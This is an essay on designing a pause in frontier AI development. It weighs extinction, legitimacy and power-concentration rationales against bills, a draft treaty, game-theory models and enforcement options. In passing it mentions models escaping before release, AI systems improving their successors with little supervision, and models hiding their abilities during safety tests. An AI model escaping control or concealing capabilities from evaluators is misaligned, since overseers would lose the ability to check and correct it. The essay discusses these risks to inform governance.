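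Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. The same argument applies to a pause, which would sacrifice more value than most rules. But a pause has one advantage in enforcement, because inspectors can more easily see whether a huge data centre is training a new model than whether a minister still makes her own decisions.

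### Whether a pause would itself concentrate power

When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, Ball replied that a prohibition would make the concentration of power worse. As thezvi reports it, he argues that countries will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless a "global organization with essentially unchecked power" stops them, and he considers such an organization the greater danger. He also doubted that research could continue under a prohibition that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building it.

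The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can state a shared aim before they agree on how to carry it out. He also questioned whether enforcement would look the way Ball described, and asked why it would be worse than doing nothing even if it did. Max Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters didn't first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and thought a prohibition could achieve the same safety with much less central control than Ball supposed.

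Alexander and Tegmark successfully defend the statement, which only had to say what its signatories wanted. But they don't show that anyone could enforce a prohibition without a dangerous authority, and anyone drafting an actual pause would have to address that question. Simeon's reply is more relevant to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in most of the world but has no troops or bombs. An AI agency that could only count chips, visit large data centres and report what it found would likewise have little power to abuse. Ball fears something close to an agency that runs the only permitted laboratory for advanced AI, or that can order air strikes on other laboratories.

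His objection also grows stronger the longer a pause lasts. Today only a few very large data centres can train frontier AI, so inspectors can leave nearly everyone alone. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, smaller sites will be able to do the same work, so inspectors would have to watch many more of them. A pause that lasted for decades might therefore require surveillance of ordinary businesses and universities, which a one-year pause does not.

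Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a sudden leap in AI capabilities more likely, and that such a leap could give one or a few AI systems immense power. Like Bostrom, she points out that chips would keep improving if a pause stopped only training, so developers could advance rapidly once it ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

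The same figures make the argument much less worrying for short pauses, since six months at that rate would add about 15 per cent and two years about 74 per cent. A government could also raise the permitted level in steps when the pause ended. Belrose had already objected that hardware would still become available to developers faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians might not follow a careful schedule. Both points are reasonable, so a long pause that doesn't cover chips may well produce the concentration its supporters want to avoid.

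Belrose also objects that a pause would probably not cover every country, so development would move to places with looser rules and some researchers would carry on illegally. Participants in the same debate answered that a national pause was meant to prepare for international rules, and that decades of controls on nuclear weapons hadn't led to a world dictatorship. But if the international rules never came, a country that paused alone would have made its own companies less powerful and rival countries, some of them dictatorships, more powerful. Anyone who wants a pause to prevent concentration of power should take this seriously, because the pause might increase it instead.

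Whether a pause would protect the leading companies depends largely on the threshold the law sets. If the law forbids only systems more capable than today's best, the leaders have to stop while everyone else can catch up, which spreads power. But if it forbids training at a level the leaders have already passed, it preserves their lead.

The most dangerous kind of pause would stop companies but exempt governments, which would leave the only advanced AI programme with the people who already control the army. Even a law without exemptions could drive the work into secret state projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded a hidden weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Large data centres are harder to hide than germ laboratories because they use so much electricity, but a determined government could disguise what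 it was running in them. A pause meant to prevent a monopoly of power therefore has to bind governments as well as companies, and foreign inspectors have to be able to check both.

### Which kinds of concentration justify a pause

| Form of concentration | Milder measures | Is the power reason enough for a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| One company dominates a market | Competition law | No |
| Workers in some occupations lose bargaining power | Taxes, cash payments, labour law | No |
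| A government plans to automate its army and police | A statute against that use | Not while courts can enforce the statute |
| People gradually lose influence over the economy and the state | Limits on AI decisions, taxes on AI profits | Possibly, to gain time for lasting protections |
| One company or leader is about to have sole control of a superintelligence | Audits and shared control, if they are ready in time | Yes, until several independent bodies share control |

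Sole control is the clearest case for a pause because the harm would be grave and perhaps impossible to undo, and milder measures would come too late. The evidence that anyone is close to sole control is still weak, so the standard set earlier rules out a long pause now. A short pause could be justified if a developer were about to let AI systems improve one another with little supervision, because a lead of a few months could then become permanent.

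Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge. A halt to training new models wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers with the models they already have. It would help only if today's models can't replace most people and the next ones could, and nobody knows whether that's true. People would also have to use the pause to create protections that would outlast it, such as guaranteed incomes that ministers couldn't withdraw and a rule that humans must command the police. Without such protections, institutions would go back to replacing people as soon as the pause ended, and its supporters would have to ask for another.

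The risk of concentrated power can also justify a pause when the threat is that someone will dominate a single country. If a president who had already stopped obeying the courts were a few months from having an army that needed no human soldiers, a statute would be useless and halting the programme would be very valuable. But the president would have to enforce the halt, so citizens and legislators have to act earlier, while the programme still depends on engineers, suppliers and officers who can refuse to continue.

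## Choosing what to stop, where and at what point

Anyone who drafts a pause has to choose which activity to stop, what triggers the pause, which countries it covers, what may continue and how inspectors will check compliance. The right choices depend on the reason for pausing. For example, a rule that keeps one company from monopolising a powerful model would do little to prevent extinction. Similarly, the fact that Americans have not voted on AI is a poor reason to halt training in India.

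### Training and research

The extinction reason is mainly a reason to stop training, since a model might escape before anyone sells it. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, it would also ban much of the work that might lead there. Its limits on training depend on the number of computing operations:

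| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are far below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and at least 50 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The threshold in the Sanders superintelligence bill is ten times higher.

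Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves. The draft agreement cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of just under 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold.

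A pause meant to prevent extinction therefore has to restrict research too, unless it is very short. The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

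Restricting research is the hardest part of the plan to accept, because it would silence people who will never train a large model. The draft calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". It cites a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who produced it. American courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

The draft also leaves a gap by letting people keep running existing models. It would allow this because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. The gap has since widened, as companies now report that AI does a growing share of that research. If training stopped but existing models kept looking for better methods, much of the danger would remain. An updated draft would have to restrict the use of models for AI research too, and it is harder to check what a model is working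 on than whether someone is training a new one.

The legitimacy reason requires stopping much less, only the steps that would pre-empt a public decision. Ordinary research can continue. Although nobody can withdraw a published method, any more than a published model, someone still has to use the method to train a model, and a legislature can forbid that as long as training needs a large data centre.

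If the reason to pause is to prevent concentrated power, who can use a system matters more than whether it has been trained. A company that sells its best model to everyone on the day it finishes training has little chance to dominate them with it. The first things to stop are therefore exclusive use by a few insiders and automated command of the police. Training itself needs to stop only if nobody could keep the insiders from using the finished system.

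### New data centres

American politicians have had more success in stopping data centre construction than in stopping AI training. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, six months before his superintelligence bill. The act would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing centres could keep operating, and developers could still train models in them.

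The bill's findings combine all the reasons for a pause. They include Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, a prediction by Larry Ellison of Oracle that constant AI surveillance will keep citizens "on their best behavior", and the electricity a planned data centre in Louisiana will use. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders objected on grounds of both power and legitimacy to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy.

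In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its operative sections match those of the Senate bill. In the statement *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited sexually explicit deepfakes and the government's use of AI companies to watch Americans. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber.

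States and cities have moved faster, for more local reasons. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported one halt in July. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium that month, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", but by December the governor-elect had promised to order one on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In California, officials passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and October, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

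| Place | What would stop | Stated reasons | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Safety of humanity; jobs; surveillance; power of technology companies; energy and environment | Senate bill referred to committee, March 2026; House bill introduced, June 2026 |
| New York | New large data centres, for up to a year | Environment; electricity grid | Announced, July 2026 |
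| New Mexico | New large data centres, possibly for 18 months | Electricity costs; water | In preparation, December 2026 |
| Oakland, California | New approvals, for 45 days | Electricity, water and air pollution; fear of job losses, among opponents across the state | Passed, October 2026 |

A town surely doesn't need to show a risk of extinction before it halts a data centre that would drain its wells. Someone who thinks only extinction risk justifies a pause can fairly reply that this stops one building, and that AI development will continue elsewhere. Local moratoria are therefore a weak way to pause AI.

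The federal bill would be harder to avoid, but it serves some of the three reasons for a pause better than others. It is too slow to guard against extinction, because developers could keep training in existing data centres while their methods improved. It would also affect other countries, by banning exports of AI hardware to any that lack comparable laws. Few countries would qualify, because their laws would have to, among other things, share the wealth from AI with the public.

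The bill would eventually let affected communities approve or reject each data centre. These votes wouldn't address the legitimacy reason for a pause, because a town that accepts a building for the tax revenue hasn't authorised the superintelligence that someone might train inside it, and people elsewhere would have had no vote. The bill could also concentrate power further, because companies with large data centres would keep them while newcomers couldn't build any. The ban on upgrades would reduce that advantage over time by preventing the leaders from installing newer chips.

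### The trigger

The trigger is the event or measurement that starts a pause. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban on training would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, without waiting for an accident. That suits a pause meant to prevent extinction, since the first serious accident might be the one that causes it.

The researchers would rather limit training by what the resulting system could do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance, so their draft limits computing power instead. A numerical limit also leaves governments less to argue about. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable each year as methods improve. The draft therefore lets the head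 of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it.

If the reason for a pause is legitimacy, the natural trigger is a developer's plan to take an irreversible step. The developer would have to announce the plan and wait for an accountable body to decide, but nobody would need to prove that the step was dangerous. Legislators would have to define such steps in advance, or each developer would decide for itself which ones counted. They could use computing power as a measure here too, for instance by requiring notice of any training run ten times larger than the last one the public had accepted.

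A fixed amount of computing is a poor trigger for a pause meant to prevent concentration of power, because the danger depends on how far one developer is ahead of everyone else. Ten companies with equally capable models are less likely to produce a dictator than one company with a secret model that took less computing to train. Inspectors would have to compare each company's best internal model with the best model outsiders can use, and act when the gap passed a set size. A company could hide its lead by keeping its best model from the inspectors. For a government, the trigger could be a budget request or contract for AI that would let the government command soldiers or police without human officers.

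### Which countries to include

A superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would be equally dangerous to Americans whether a company in Dubai or California built it. So a pause meant to prevent extinction has to cover every country that could build one. In its draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but made no effort to stop others, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025. The institute proposes starting with the United States and China, inviting every other country to join, and denying AI chips to those that refuse.

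A pause for lack of authorisation can be national, because a legislature can decide for its own citizens even if other countries decide differently. Its main limit is how far rivals might advance during it. When a pause is meant to stop someone from taking power, who has to pause depends on who might take it. If the worry is a coup in Washington, American law is enough, provided it binds the government as well as companies. If the worry is that either China or the United States will dominate the other, both countries have to stop.

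### Whether rival states would gain by pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that a great power can sometimes do better by pausing than by racing. Critics of a global pause often say that racing is better whatever the other power does. The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing for safety.

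A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C.

Suppose the other state pauses. A state then does at least as well by pausing too if

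C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1.

Here r is the risk that a state that races and wins then loses control, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.15. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, which is 0.5 for evenly matched states. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, one of the paper's cases, each state gains by joining a pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8.

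A state has less reason to pause if its rival is racing. For the same evenly matched states with W at 1, C must be at least 8.9 for a state to prefer pausing while the other races. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Their choices then depend on whether they trust each other to pause, which is why inspection matters so much.

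The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause because it has more to gain from cutting corners. If the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, its threshold for joining a pause drops to 0.4, but the laggard's rises to 2.8.

Extinction would surely be more than a few times as bad as winning would be good, so the condition looks easy to meet, provided leaders believe in the risk. If they thought racing carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the threshold for evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 3.5. It doesn't rise further because the model assumes that a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

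A more serious weakness is that the states in the model never really stop, because even when both pause, one of them goes on to win safely. The model also leaves out what states would lose by giving up the prize or waiting for it. It therefore describes an agreement to build superintelligence carefully better than one that forbids it for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including the single move and the limit of two players. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

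They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite public letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. These are evidence of concern, but Trump's refusal in 2026 to slow development shows that concern doesn't always lead to restraint.

The power reason gives rivals a weaker motive to pause, and sometimes a motive to race. If each state fears that the other would use superintelligence to dominate it, W is close to 1, which raises the threshold. Still, rivals have sometimes accepted limits without fearing extinction. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan and other powers limited their warships and scrapped dozens of them. This spared them an expensive contest that none could be sure of winning, though Japan renounced the treaty in 1934. A similar bargain over AI is conceivable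 while the two sides are closely matched and each can check on the other.

Leaders in Washington and Beijing also have reason to fear that someone at home might use a superintelligence to overthrow them. That gives each government a motive to control its own developers, but it can do so by taking over their programme, without asking its rival to stop anything.

The legitimacy reason gives rivals the least motive to pause. A government that doesn't answer to voters has little to gain by waiting for their approval. A democracy that pauses to consult its citizens would like its rivals to pause too, so that it doesn't fall behind, but it can offer them little in return except its own restraint. Other governments can complain that nobody asked their citizens, but most of them have little influence over the states that build frontier AI.

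### What may continue

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using existing models and would encourage research on specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Its technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, and might let such projects exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision. With these exemptions, the pause would delay fewer cures.

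A pause for lack of authorisation can allow much more, including new models about as capable as present ones. If the reason is concentration of power, the order should also let competitors catch up with the leader and let companies give outsiders access to their best systems.

The draft agreement allows lighter inspection of data centres that matter to national security, because governments would otherwise refuse to join. That concession may be sensible if the aim is to prevent extinction, but military data centres are among the last places to exempt if the aim is to prevent a seizure of power.

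### Checking and enforcing

The draft agreement relies on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory.

Governments would have to register every connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to do this, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone staying just under the registration limit would struggle to break the ban on large training runs.

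Finding existing chips is harder. A site with 100,000 of them uses too much electricity to hide, and the draft suggests that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than about 100 are quite difficult to find, so governments would depend on sales records and informants.

Research is even harder to police, because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do it. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, but this would be a heavy burden on scientists who may have broken no rules.

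If a country suspects cheating, it can ask for an inspection of the site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the governing council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each rely on its own intelligence agencies and by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

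Enforcement begins with measures such as trade sanctions. If they fail, member countries may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never joined. Their actions must be necessary and proportionate, and other members agree not to retaliate. An attack on a country with nuclear weapons could still start a war that killed millions. Only a high and well-supported estimate of extinction risk could justify accepting that danger. The central authority that Ball fears would also be hard to avoid.

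The other two reasons usually don't justify anything so drastic. If a developer hasn't consulted the public, the right response is a domestic court order backed by fines, not the bombing of a foreign data centre. A pause meant to prevent concentrated power may need to restrain the government itself, so the inspectors should answer to the legislature, the courts or other countries, and the law should protect officials who report a secret programme.

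| Choice | Extinction reason | Legitimacy reason | Power reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to stop | Large training runs; research that makes general-purpose AI more capable; AI research done by AI | Steps that would pre-empt a public decision | Exclusive use of far superior systems; automated command of soldiers and police; training only if nobody could control its use |
| Trigger | A low limit on computing, in force from the start | Notice that a developer plans an irreversible step | A large lead over everyone else, or a government contract |
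| Reach | Every country able to build superintelligence | The country whose public is deciding | Everyone who might gain sole control, including governments |
| What may continue | Existing models; specialised systems | Nearly all present AI and research | Widely shared systems; competitors catching up |
| Checking | Chip registers; foreign inspectors; monitoring of researchers | Public notices; courts | Inspectors independent of the company and the government |
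| Final sanction | Sabotage or military strikes | Court orders and fines | Shutting down the system; for a foreign threat, sanctions |

### One order, drafted three times

Suppose that the largest AI system now on sale took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is an invented figure. A drafter concerned only with extinction might adapt the draft agreement like this:

> No company or government may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing system further. Nobody may do research, or use AI to do research, that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Owners must register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and admit inspectors. This order takes effect when the United States and China have both ratified it. Members must deny AI chips to countries that do not join.

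A drafter whose only concern is authorisation might write a national law:

> A company or public agency must give Congress public notice before it trains a system with more than ten times the computing power used to train any system now on sale, publishes a model more capable than any already published, or lets AI systems improve their successors without human approval of each step. It may not proceed until Congress votes its approval. Congress must vote by a date fixed in this Act.

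For the power reason, the law would regulate use first:

> No company or public agency, including the armed forces, may use a general-purpose AI system far more capable than any available to outsiders until three independent bodies jointly control access to it. No one may train such a system before those bodies control the computers it will run on. Inspectors who answer to Congress and the courts may enter any site, including a classified one.

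| Project | Extinction draft | Legitimacy draft | Power draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model with three times the computing of today's largest and plans to sell it at once | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless the model would be far ahead of all others |
| The American military secretly trains a system with twenty times the computing, for its own use | Stops it, if inspectors find it | Stops it, if anyone learns of it | Stops it, and lets inspectors look for it |
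| A company publishes a model it has already trained, more capable than any published before | Lets it through, but limits further training | Stops it until Congress votes | Lets it through |
| A hospital trains a diagnostic system with 10²³ operations | Lets it through, with inspectors' approval | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| A company in a country outside the agreement trains a model with 10²⁷ operations | Doesn't bind it, but denies it chips | Lets it through | Lets it through |

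The secret military project breaks all three rules, but it is more likely to be caught under some drafts than others. Under the extinction draft, foreign intelligence agencies might notice the data centre, but the United States could veto the inspection if the order kept the draft agreement's voting rule. The legitimacy draft relies on a public notice that the people running a secret project would never file. If Congress approved the project in a closed session, elected representatives would have made the decision, but the public could not have objected in time. Only the power draft gives inspectors a right to enter classified sites, and they would still depend on officers to let them in.

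The drafts disagree most about the open-weight release, in which a company publishes the weights so that anyone can run a copy. The extinction draft allows it because the company has already done the training. That draft limits how much further training others may do, but the limit would be hard to enforce, since 16 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. A cautious drafter might therefore ban the release as well. The legitimacy draft bans it because nobody could recall the copies if Congress later objected. The power draft allows it because the release gives rivals and ordinary users what only one company had before.

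Someone who wants a pause for all three reasons can't just combine the drafts, because the combined order would forbid the release and leave the company as the model's only user until Congress voted. The drafter would have to decide whether publishing the model is more dangerous than leaving it in one company's hands, or require the company to give outsiders supervised access while Congress deliberates.

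## Choosing when to resume and who decides

The reason for a pause determines what should end it. People who stopped because AI might kill everyone need evidence that it has become safe enough before they resume. If they stopped because the work wasn't authorised, the pause should last until a body entitled to decide has voted. If they feared concentrated power, work can resume once limits on that power exist and someone has tested them.

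An exit condition that doesn't match the reason for a pause can end the pause too early or prolong it needlessly. Under the House version of the Sanders superintelligence bill, the pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules, without anyone having learned whether AI had become safer.

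### Broad scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which now has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say how to measure either condition, so legislators would have to decide that.

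The consensus has to be about a specific project, with a known design, training method and site. Scientists might agree that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle and still not know whether a particular company should be allowed to build one. A survey like the one by AI Impacts couldn't measure consensus about a specific project, because few respondents would have examined the system. A standing panel could measure it by having each member study the project, publish an estimate of the risk, and explain it. The condition for going ahead might be that nine-tenths of the members put the risk below a limit agreed beforehand, so that one or two holdouts couldn't block the project.

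The United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI is a possible model. It has 40 researchers from many regions and disciplines and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Under a nine-tenths rule, 36 of them would have to be satisfied. But the panel's current job is to gather evidence for policymakers, and it doesn't have the access to company secrets that it would need to certify a system. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to the federal government or industry on AI safeguards, so they might trust such a body more than the alternatives.

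The panel would also need better evidence than tests can supply. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can clearly do so, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have hidden what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes for similar reasons that tests can establish a minimum level of ability but no maximum, and can't reliably predict what future models will do. A convincing case for safety would therefore need some understanding of why the system behaves as it does, and a record of correct predictions about earlier systems.

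Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that developers have to show their national authorities that a system won't cross agreed red lines, and that an international body set standards and check that countries apply them. Putting the burden on developers makes sense because they have the information, but the authorities need enough expert staff to notice a bad argument.

### Ball's objection and the replies

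Dean Ball doubted that research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule, and he would have objected less to a permanent ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed that the drafters included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Simeon thought that developers could prove a system safe before building it. thezvi, who also signed, doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and said the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

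This last reply fits the statement best, since a consensus is a weaker standard than a proof. But it doesn't fully answer Ball's worry. Researchers have to build fairly capable systems to find out whether a method of controlling AI works on very capable ones, and a vague law might forbid that. The law could permit research up to a stated limit and raise the limit as results come in. If the limit were far below today's frontier, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, much of what researchers learned might not apply to stronger systems.

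A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. The reader suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever, or until a secret military project or China made the ban pointless.

New medicines and airliners come close to passing both tests. Regulators approve them only after specialists are broadly satisfied that they are safe, and most people use them willingly. Hardly any technology passed both tests before somebody built the first version. But a superintelligence that escaped during its first trial would endanger everyone, so it is reasonable to ask for more in advance than we do for a medicine, which a company can first try on a few dozen volunteers.

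Recombinant DNA research in Cambridge also comes close to disproving the claim that no technology could pass the test. The scientists at Asilomar had agreed on precautions before the city's board approved the work. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) reports that the board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, chose safeguards strikingly similar to the scientists'. It also credits the clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to the city, though being near Harvard and MIT must have helped.

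### Strong public buy-in

In November 2026 Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CBS who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one, honestly no one," Amodei answered, and said he was deeply uncomfortable about it. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) argued in response that customers already steer AI through the market, and that a society which voted on every advance would probably stop advancing because fear outweighs everything else. The point about voting may be true, but nobody is proposing a vote on every advance, and the Future of Life Institute wants to require public support for only one technology. Townhall also praises the American founders for filtering democracy through representatives, which is a good argument for letting Congress decide rather than Amodei.

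Polls are the cheapest way to measure public support, but Tang and Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, observe that polls give only broad indications of what people would accept. A referendum would give a clearer answer, but the United States has no procedure for a national one, and it would be open to a new kind of manipulation. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes campaigners using AI to draft ballot initiatives, collect signatures and persuade voters. A company seeking approval for a superintelligence would own some of the best tools for this.

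For a national pause, a vote of the legislature is the most practical test. "Strong" support could mean a 60 per cent majority, or two votes some months apart, so that the decision doesn't depend on a passing mood.

Whether ending a pause requires both scientific consensus and an authorised decision depends on why people imposed it. Scientific consensus would be enough if the only reason was extinction risk. If the only reason was legitimacy, an authorised decision would be enough, provided the people deciding knew what the scientists thought. The Future of Life Institute gives both reasons, so it needs both conditions. But the preamble to its statement also mentions disempowerment and lost freedoms, and neither condition tests for those directly. For example, scientists could agree that a system was controllable even if it obeyed only one man, who could use it to take away other people's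 freedoms.

### Landemore and Tang's proposal

Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, suggest in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a citizens' assembly could help developers and governments slow down together. They describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules in America, so ending the international race would take away the companies' best excuse.

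Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the others do. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only for fear that someone else will. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on.

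An invented example shows how fragile this is. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a failed hunt is worth nothing. A hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 75 per cent. With four other hunters who are each 95 per cent likely to stay, that chance is 81 per cent. If each is only 90 per cent likely to stay, it falls to 66 per cent, and the hunter should take the hare.

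Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what leaders believe. The model by Roussel and colleagues is a stag hunt only if leaders think the harm from losing control would moderately exceed the benefit of winning. If they think the harm would be smaller than that, racing is better whatever the rival does, so they won't wait. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained about fearmongering and "vicious competition".

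If leaders do believe in the danger, they need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which provides some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

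In an essay a month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out three stages that could lead to such an assembly:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people all over the world what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it.
2. People would then discuss the draft answers with each other online, with AI systems as moderators.
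3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

Landemore would have the United Nations convene the last stage. It would produce a set of AI principles with about the legal force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments that ignore it face some consequences. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips.

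The 2021 Global Assembly on climate shows one way to choose the members. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, asked local groups to recruit several candidates near each one, and held a second lottery among those candidates to match the world's mix of ages, sexes and education.

Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualistic than any society. A summary written by such models could distort what people told them. The companies whose authority is in question would also conduct the consultation, which is awkward.

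The assembly has a more serious weakness as a witness. Ordinary people can't inspect a data centre or tell whether a company has hidden a training run, so they would depend on the same inspectors whom rivals distrust. China's government could punish its members when they went home, and American officials would know it. The assembly seems better suited to judging how much risk is acceptable, and whether inspectors' findings meet that standard, than to catching cheats.

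### How earlier assemblies performed

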